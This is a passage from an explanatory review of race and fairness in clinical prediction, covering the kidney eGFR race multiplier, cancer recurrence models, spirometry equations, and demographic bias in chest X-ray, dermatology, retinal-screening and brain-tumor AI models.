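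Suppose three Black men's kidneys failed at the same pace. The first saw the same doctor every year, and his chart includes a 2019 result of 18 without the multiplier and 21 with it, so his waiting time now starts in 2019. The second had similar results, but at clinics and emergency departments whose records his transplant center cannot see. The formula delayed him just as much, but he gets no credit for it. The third learned that he had kidney disease only when he needed emergency dialysis. The rule correctly gives him no credit, because he had never been tested and so the formula never delayed him. Yet he had the worst care of the three, and the first man is now further ahead of him.

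Khazanchi told Oza that the policy "inherently prioritizes people who had consistent access to care". The Chicago data support this only in part. Candidates who received no correction were more likely to have blood tests only from their time on dialysis as evidence (53%, compared with 33% of successful candidates), but the two groups did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighborhood deprivation. Everyone in the study had already reached a transplant list, so the study excluded the people with the worst access.

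National results also suggest that patients' records affected who received a correction. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold, who found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year and that the share varied between centers. Some centers may have searched harder for records, or had more patients who qualified. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had more old test results to show.

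Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients navigators to help them request old records. These requests are urgent because some clinics have reportedly erased results that used the race-based formula. Even if every record were found, other barriers would remain. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund describes the policy as repaying a historical debt and says that getting onto the waiting list remains the main challenge.

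### Cancer models that omit race

In other models, leaving out race can make predictions worse for minority patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) examined models that estimate the risk of colorectal cancer returning within three years. These estimates help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient after surgery. The study used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California. The cancer returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of White patients.

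One version of the model used clinical features such as tumor stage, and another added race and ethnicity. The table shows both versions' errors at a 5% threshold.

| | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
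| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Without race, the model missed almost four times as large a share of recurrences in Hispanic patients as in White patients. Adding race reduced the misses in all three minority groups, but given the recurrence rates above, either version would miss about 34 recurrences in total. The version with race would miss about ten fewer in minority patients and about ten more in White patients, and it gave minority patients more false alarms. The effect was much like lowering the threshold for the three minority groups and raising it for White patients.

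The calibration results better support including race. Khor and colleagues measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when the risk estimates are spread out correctly. A slope above 1 means the estimates are too close together, so they are too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. For Black patients, the slope was 1.51 without race in the formula and 1.09 with it.

Khor and colleagues correctly conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, but net benefit for Black patients was slightly higher without race, at 72.5% of the maximum compared with 70.9%. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have been better than using either version of the model. Whether to include race also depends on how harmful a missed recurrence is compared with an unnecessary test. A 5% threshold treats a missed recurrence as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary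 test.

If fairness means offering the same care to patients with the same clinical features, a clinical formula should omit race. If it means giving disadvantaged groups the resources they need to achieve similar health, the formula may need to include race, at least until developers find clinical variables that can replace it.

### When race makes up for missing data

A related argument is that a race term can correct for poorer data on Black patients. Suppose a cancer model uses family history to predict risk in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 300 people have a family history of the disease and a 12% risk, and the other 700 have a 3% risk. Clinics recorded every family history in group A but only half of those in group B.

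| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with no recorded family history | 700 | 850 |
| Of these, people who will develop the cancer | 21 | 39 |
| Actual risk | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Estimate from a model without group | 3.9% | 3.9% |

If the screening threshold is 4%, the model that omits group would offer screening to none of these people. It would miss the 150 in group B who have an unrecorded family history. A model that included group would estimate their risk at 4.6% and screen them.

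The correction is crude, because it would also screen 700 people in group B whose risk is only 3%. Asking everyone in the group about family history would be better. The argument also depends on accurate labels. In the earlier example of missed diagnoses, including the group variable halved group B's estimates, because the training records understated the group's illness. Including race can therefore compensate for missing inputs, but it can also reproduce errors in the labels, and the same dataset may have both problems.

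### Patients who need a higher kidney estimate

Removing race from the kidney formula could keep some Black patients with cancer from getting cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. Doctors often require an eGFR of at least 60 before prescribing it. A Black patient with an estimate of 55 would not qualify, but the same 1.159 multiplier that kept another patient off the transplant list would raise the estimate to 64.

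Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*, review two studies of this problem. One used data from 340 Black participants in early cancer drug trials to simulate decisions about ten drugs. Taking race out of the older equation increased the number of patients who would be ineligible or receive a lower dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. The other found that the 2021 equation raised Black patients' odds of being ineligible for cisplatin by 48% and lowered other patients' odds by 27%. (The new equation is a fresh fit to the data, not the old one with the multiplier deleted, so it changes the estimates of non-Black patients too.)

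Neither study measured GFR directly, so it is unclear whether the lower doses undertreated patients' cancer or protected them from an overdose that the old estimate would have allowed. A Brazilian study that measured GFR in adults with solid tumors found that the 2021 creatinine equation typically overestimated it by 10 points. This suggests that overdosing may also be a danger, although the figure covers all the patients and could differ for Black patients.

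### Lung tests, jobs and compensation

In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that measures how much air comes out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value expected in a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations introduced in 2012 also used race, and gave lower expected values for Black patients. The American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral replacement in 2023.

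Suppose a Black man blows out 2.6 liters in the first second of a breathing test. That is 84% of the 3.1 liters a race-specific equation predicts for him, but 76% of the 3.4 liters a race-neutral one predicts. With a cutoff of 80%, only the race-neutral equation classifies his lungs as impaired.

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that removing race from the equations used to interpret lung function tests raised the rated severity of disease in 22.8% of Black individuals and lowered it in 19.3% of White individuals. A finding of greater impairment could lead a doctor to look for disease sooner, or increase a patient's compensation for exposure to harmful dust at work. It could also keep the patient from working as a firefighter, or make a surgeon less willing to remove a lung tumor. A finding of less impairment could have the opposite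 effects.

In US-wide projections, removing race from lung function formulas could lead about 750,000 more Black adults to fail the lung standard for firefighters and about 1.3 million more White adults to meet it, though few people in either group will ever apply for the job. Annual disability payments could rise by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans.

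Evidence is mixed on whether spirometry equations are more accurate with or without race. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) found that models of lung function fit less well without race, and warns that removing it could lead to missed disease in White patients and overdiagnosis in Black patients. But *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better than race-neutral ones at explaining breathlessness or abnormalities on chest scans.

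These results are compatible because race can help predict how much air an apparently healthy person blows out even if the lower amount is not healthy. If polluted air had damaged the lungs of some Black volunteers whose results defined "normal", a race-specific equation would treat that damage as normal for every Black patient.

Following patients over time is a better test. In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025), Vyas, Zhao and colleagues examined repeated tests from 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital. The race-neutral equation changed 110 of 988 Black patients from normal to abnormal on the volume of air blown out in one second. That volume then fell by 2.06% a year in these patients, compared with 1.59% in Black patients whom both equations classed as normal and 1.89% in those whom both classed as abnormal.

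This pattern suggests that the newly flagged patients had lung disease, but the differences were not statistically significant. The total volume of air that patients could blow out showed no such pattern. Vyas and colleagues also lacked data on deaths, so the sickest patients may have dropped out of the comparison.

Compensation rules have been slower to change than clinical guidelines. Most US states use the American Medical Association's guides to assess workers' injuries. According to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*, the next update will drop race from lung assessments. Khazanchi and other physicians who proposed the change also want a remedy for workers who may have been underpaid because of the old equations, much as OPTN restored waiting time.

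### Remove race, keep it or measure something better

Supporters of removal argue that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one patient's muscles or lungs. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that include race, though Oza notes that dozens remain. The nephrologist Vanessa Grubbs told Oza that opponents of the change to the kidney formula had said it would not resolve disparities. The change did not end disparities, but the transplant results show that it reduced one.

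Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, raises the more practical objection that new lung equations suddenly shift the thresholds for transplant referral, drug treatment and entry to clinical trials, which could delay diagnoses. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, accept the point but conclude that the thresholds themselves need re-evaluation because every reference equation has limits. Wallbanks also fears that laboratories will stop recording race, which would make disparities harder to study. Laboratories can avoid this by keeping race in the patient's record but leaving it out of the calculation.

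The case for keeping race in a model is stronger when medical records poorly capture the causes of the predicted outcome, as with cancer recurrence, and when a higher estimate leads to more care. Critics reply that including race treats the effects of racism as a fixed property of a group, and Khor and colleagues themselves call it a short-term solution. An accurate race term can also do harm when the estimate leads to less care, as with the childbirth calculator that steered non-White women toward cesareans. Developers therefore need to know how clinicians will act on a higher estimate before deciding whether to keep race.

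The third position is to replace race with a better measurement. For kidney function, the leading option is cystatin C, a protein most cells produce. Muscle mass and diet do not affect it, and it varies less with race than creatinine does. When researchers combined the two markers in a 2012 equation, the upward adjustment for Black patients fell from 16% to 8%, which suggests that race had partly been a proxy for something a blood test could measure.

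Measuring cystatin C can also reveal differences between racial groups that remain after race is removed from the formula. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) compared race-free estimates for 9,691 American adults. Using creatinine alone, rather than creatinine and cystatin C together, moved 25% of Black participants to a worse stage of kidney disease, compared with 13% of the others. The study had no direct measurements of GFR for these people, but estimates that included cystatin C improved predictions of death, while those based on creatinine alone did not.

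Cystatin C has its own distortions, since smoking, inflammation, obesity, thyroid disease and steroid drugs all affect it. Better measurement may not make access more equal. In Medical Xpress' *How might eliminating race-based adjustments in estimates of kidney function affect kidney transplant waitlisting?* (2022), the researcher Dr. Ku describes preliminary findings that the new creatinine equation would give Black and other patients more similar waiting time before dialysis than the cystatin C equation would. If cystatin C is more accurate, a health system may have to choose between more accurate estimates and more equal waiting time.

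When a patient is close to a threshold, doctors can avoid relying on a creatinine estimate alone. Costa e Silva and colleagues recommend adding cystatin C or measuring GFR directly when a Black patient's estimate is near the cutoff for a cancer drug. The same approach would suit patients of any race, since a few points of error near a cutoff can change their treatment. Direct measurement takes two to six blood samples over four to 24 hours. Researchers are developing a skin sensor that tracks a fluorescent tracer as the kidneys clear it, which could make the test much easier.

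## Do fairness metrics track equity in imaging and hospital care?

Researchers could measure the effect of the kidney formula because transplant programs record when each patient receives a kidney. Most imaging studies, by contrast, test a model on stored scans, so they describe its errors in detail but not its effect on patients.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, asked whether models wrongly label patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. They trained neural networks on 707,626 X-rays of 129,819 patients from three US hospitals, in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda. One label, "no finding", meant that the image had none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images with a recorded disease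 that the model labeled "no finding", which is 100% minus the sensitivity for any disease.

Only the Boston data included race and insurance. There, the models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. They often missed it even more in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, they missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. The models also missed more disease in women and younger patients in the Stanford data, but in the Bethesda data they missed it most often in men and people over 80. The estimate for people over 80 came from only 37 images, and the Bethesda hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

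The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, whereas a model that was simply worse for those groups would have made more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. But using a single threshold for all groups produces the same pattern whenever one group has lower estimated risks than another, even if the estimates are correct. The researchers also chose the threshold that maximized F1, the measure that failed both of Van Calster's standards, so the threshold did not reflect any clinician's view of how bad a missed disease is.

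Predictive parity gave nearly the opposite result. When the models called a patient healthy, they tended to be right more often for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients and 600 of 1,000 old patients are ill. Among the young, a model wrongly calls 30 ill patients healthy and correctly calls 850 patients healthy. Among the old, those numbers are 60 and 300. The model misses 30% of the ill young patients and only 10% of the ill old ones, but its "healthy" results are wrong 3% of the time for the young and 17% of the time for the old.

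### The dispute over the labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that differences in the data could produce these results. The groups differed in age and in how common disease was. Among women over 40 in the Stanford data, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women were labeled "no finding", compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. With such differences, a single threshold should be expected to give unequal error rates. Developers can correct for this by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, because the same features on an X-ray indicate the same disease in every group.

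Mislabeling is harder to correct. If doctors overlook disease more often in one group, the same features are labeled as disease in one group and as healthy in another. The 2021 study split its data at random, so its test labels would contain the same kinds of errors as its training labels.

As in the earlier example, a model that repeats doctors' missed diagnoses can look accurate in both groups, while one that catches them looks worse. If doctors recorded only 150 of group B's 200 cases, a model that correctly flagged all 200 would seem to raise 50 false alarms.

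Mislabeling can therefore hide bias, but it does not fully explain the 2021 results. A model that corrected the doctors' mistakes would seem to overdiagnose the underserved group, but these models seemed to underdiagnose it. Differences in age and disease rates are a simpler explanation.

The labels had another weakness, because software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. In *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves called these labels "silver" at best. When researchers compared some of the Stanford labels with radiologists' own annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. A later test of four such labeling tools against three radiologists found bias by age, according to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*.

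A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), made a related criticism, and the researchers published one reply to both. Their original paper had already acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases. It also argued that lower disease rates do not justify a higher rate of missed disease, because a patient whom a model wrongly classifies as healthy may wait longer for care, whatever caused the error.

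That is a good reason to worry about the gap, and Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm could be the same. But the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital might need a different threshold, new labels or a better model, and the 2021 results could not show which.

### A gap at the threshold

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested some of these explanations on a much larger scale. They built 133 models from 13 public image encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. Each model detected one condition, and for 117 of them this was a chest X-ray finding, such as pneumonia or a fracture. Each had a single threshold, set to detect 80% of cases in validation data. A false positive in this study means that a model detected a condition the patient didn't have, whereas in the 2021 study it meant a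 false "no finding".

The table shows the gaps between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values, in the two hospitals that recorded race.

| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
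| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median gap in AUROC (gap expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |

The models seemed to rank patients about equally well in each group, but the shared threshold produced more false alarms in some groups than in others. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as one would expect if its scores were lower overall.

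With patients from all hospitals pooled, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC. This result was misleading because all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and 77% of the Asian ones came from Stanford, so comparing those two groups largely meant comparing two hospitals.

The pattern hardly depended on how the encoder was trained. It persisted when the researchers trained encoders on racially balanced images or removed demographic words from the accompanying reports, and it appeared even in an encoder with random weights. Balancing an encoder's training images is therefore unlikely to remove the gap.

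Part of the cause may be how hospitals take X-rays. Patients who are too ill to stand often have a portable X-ray taken from the front, while others have one taken from behind. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age with the same view in the same hospital, the number of models with a significant racial gap in false positives fell to 88. They also cite Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view, which a hospital could do without using patients' race.

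Despite these results, the models may still have ranked some groups less accurately than others. In Boston, a gap in AUROC usually had to exceed about 0.08 to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple tests. The comparison also relied on recorded labels, so it could not detect illness that radiologists had missed.

### Foundation models and radiologists

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022) studied one pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. According to the Radiological Society of North America, the researchers tested it on 42,884 patients. It classified disease less well than a reference model and showed disparities by sex and race.

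In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a newer foundation model that learned from X-rays and their written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it was as good as or better than three radiologists at detecting three findings. But the differences between demographic groups in missed disease were larger for the model than for the radiologists.

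That comparison is valuable because few fairness studies include human readers. However, the reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, greatly overstate the certainty. A sample of 666 images is too small to support them, and they probably come from comparing 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the same images.

The study also reports a 24-point gap between women and men in missed cases of multiple lung nodules, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points. Only 102 images showed this finding. If half were of women, the interval should extend about 17 points on either side of the estimate.

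The evidence on age is stronger. In tens of thousands of Boston X-rays, the rate at which CheXzero wrongly called women healthy was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. CheXzero learned without disease labels but still showed the pattern found in 2021, although differences in disease rates could again explain part of it.

### Fairness at one hospital may not transfer to another

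A correction that closes a gap at one hospital may not work elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined models for chest X-rays (using six datasets from around the world), skin images and eye images. Models corrected to be fair on data like their training data were not consistently fair on data from new places. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographics were often fairer on the new data.

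A correction that equalizes sensitivity at one hospital can create a gap at another. In a made-up example, a model finds 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups. At the first hospital, 75% of group A's cases are severe, compared with 50% of group B's, so sensitivity is 80% in group A and 70% in group B. The developer lowers group B's threshold, which raises its sensitivity to 95% for severe cases and 65% for mild ones, or 80% overall. At a second hospital, 75% of cases are severe in both groups. The corrected model's sensitivity there is 80% in group A and 87.5% in group B, whereas the original model's would have been 80% in both.

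Researchers often test on data from the same few hospitals. In the review by Liu and colleagues, 18 papers used the Stanford chest X-rays and 13 used the Boston ones. *The Case for Local AI Development* argues that software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis needs local data, because models trained elsewhere can become less accurate and less fair for groups such as former miners in southern Africa.

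Differences in disease severity can also raise a model's score for groups with poor access to care. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, point out that these groups are often scanned later, when disease is easier to see. Suppose 80 of a group's 100 cancers are advanced when scanned, and a model finds 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones, for a sensitivity of 88%. If outreach brings people in sooner, so that only 40 of the 100 cancers are advanced, sensitivity falls to 74%, even though the model now finds 36 early cancers instead of 12. A hospital that monitored only sensitivity could mistake this improvement in care for a failure of the model.

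### Knee pain and the choice of label

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a five-level scale. Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from sources within the knee that the grade leaves out.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility. They trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores, instead of the radiologist's grade, from their X-rays. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients' pain were 10 points worse on average, it would still be 9.1 points worse among patients with the same grade, and 5.7 points worse among patients with the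 same prediction. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

Comparing error rates against radiologists' grades would have hidden this disparity, just as checking the care-management model against cost hid Black patients' greater illness.

The possible benefit is large, because doctors consider X-ray severity when deciding whom to offer a knee replacement. But the experiment did not change anyone's treatment. Surgery may not be able to fix a feature that predicts pain, and finding out would require following patients after their operations. Later imaging research has not generally replaced radiologists' judgments with patients' reports. The chest X-ray models of 2026 were still trained on labels based on radiology reports.

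### Skin disease: accurate software, unequal help

Early AI models for diagnosing skin disease had large accuracy gaps between light and dark skin. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) tested three models on 656 images. Their AUROCs for telling malignant from benign lesions ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and from 0.50 to 0.57 on the darkest. Further training on the diverse images closed the gap.

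Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results for eight newer skin models, none of which had a significant gap by skin type in AUROC, sensitivity or false positive rate. The study could usually detect only AUROC gaps above about 0.07, so it would probably have found gaps as large as those reported in 2022. It could have missed smaller ones because only 689 of the 5,000 test images with a recorded skin type showed the darkest skin. Gaps by age were much larger, with a median difference of 32 percentage points in the false positive rate.

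An accurate model can still widen the gap in diagnostic accuracy between patient groups once doctors use it. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without help, both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. Suggestions from a system designed to be fair across skin tones raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but widened the gap among primary care doctors.

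This was an online simulation, so no patient's care changed. But it shows that comparing a model's errors across patient groups is not enough to judge equity, because doctors may accept or reject its advice differently for different patients. Such a system could still benefit patients with dark skin if it helped their doctors, even if it helped other patients more.

### Eye screening and who gets tested

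Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so doctors advise regular eye exams. Many patients miss them because the exams require a separate visit to a specialist. With automated screening, staff photograph the retina at an ordinary diabetes or primary care visit, and software reads the images within minutes.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, a randomized trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21. One group had an automated eye exam on the spot, and the other received a referral and education about eye care. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the second.

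The exam found abnormalities in 25 of the 81 people who had it, and 16 of those 25 went on to see an eye specialist. The software helped people get examined but did not ensure that they got follow-up care. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the software prevented loss of sight.

A larger study, *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024), compared testing rates at Johns Hopkins Medicine clinics in 2019 and 2021, before and after some of them adopted automated exams. The share of Black patients tested rose by 12.2 percentage points at clinics that adopted the exams and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The study did not assign clinics at random, and the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. But the trial's result makes it more likely that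 the software caused much of the increase.

A gain in access can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose 100 people in a group have diabetic eye disease. If 40 of them see a specialist who detects 95% of cases, the specialist finds 38. If 80 have an automated exam that detects 80%, the exam finds 64. A comparison of sensitivity would favor the specialist, although the automated exam finds 26 more cases. If the exam detected 90% of cases in another group, the gap between the groups would still be worth closing, but withdrawing the exam would be a poor way to do it.

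These gains depend on a clinic having a camera, trained staff and somewhere to refer patients. SIIM's *Who Should Make Sure AI Reaches Everyone?* notes that in lower-resource settings, the first question is often whether the infrastructure exists to run imaging AI.

### Eighteen brain tumor models

Software can outline a brain tumor on an MRI scan before surgery or radiotherapy. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 648 patients from two US centers to audit 18 open-source models that do this. Such audits are rare. The paper cites an analysis of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices, which found that 95.5% did not report the demographics of the patients used to evaluate them.

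The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of model's outline + size of expert's outline)

A Dice score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. After excluding 72 patients, Ruffle and colleagues analyzed how much of the variation in Dice and three other measures came from differences between patients and how much from the choice of model. Depending on the measure and the part of the tumor, differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation, and the choice of model accounted for 4% to 22%.

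Clinical factors had the strongest effects. Dice scores were 0.33 to 0.77 standard deviations lower for patients who had only a biopsy than for those whose surgeons removed the whole visible tumor. This may be because tumors with blurred edges are hard for both surgeons and software to outline. The models also did much worse on some parts of tumors other than glioblastoma, the most common type in the data. Only 55 of the 576 patients analyzed had another type, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

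Men's scores for the whole tumor were 0.13 standard deviations higher than women's. The evidence for this small difference fell just short of the researchers' cutoff. Their datasets did not allow a comparison by race or income, so the audit cannot show that clinical factors matter more than either.

Part of a gap in Dice scores between groups can come from the measure itself. Ferrante and Echeveste explain that Dice penalizes missed pixels more heavily in small structures. If a model misses 50 pixels of a tumor and outlines the rest perfectly, its Dice score is 0.97 when the tumor has 1,000 pixels but 0.67 when it has 100. A group with smaller tumors would get lower scores for the same number of missed pixels, although missing half of a small tumor may also matter more.

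Ruffle and colleagues also ranked the models by how evenly they performed across patients, using economists' measures of income inequality. Newer and more accurate models tended to perform more evenly, and one model ranked first on both accuracy and evenness. But a model that outlined every tumor equally badly would get a perfect score for evenness, which is another form of leveling down. The researchers call this evenness equity, but it is much narrower than the WHO definition they cite because it does not include patients' treatment or health.

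A hospital could still use the results. Asking a specialist to check the outlines of less common tumors, or adding more examples of those tumors to the training data, would probably help more than switching models.

### Did the scores and the care move together?

| Case | Fairness evidence | Evidence about care | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Racial gaps mainly at the shared threshold | None on whether changing it helps patients | Unknown |
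| Transfer between hospitals | Corrections often do not last | None on treatment | A fair score is weak evidence about care elsewhere |
| Knee pain | A new label explained more of the racial gap in pain | No one's treatment changed | Promising but untested |
| Skin disease | The software was designed to be fair | In a simulation, primary care doctors' gap widened | They moved apart |
| Diabetic eye screening | Equal accuracy was not the main result | More people had exams, including Black patients | Access improved without a parity metric |
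| Brain tumors | Patients' differences mattered more than the choice of model | None on treatment | Unknown |

The best evidence of better care comes from eye screening, where the share of patients tested rose. Group fairness metrics usually don't measure this share, because they are calculated only from people a model has already assessed.
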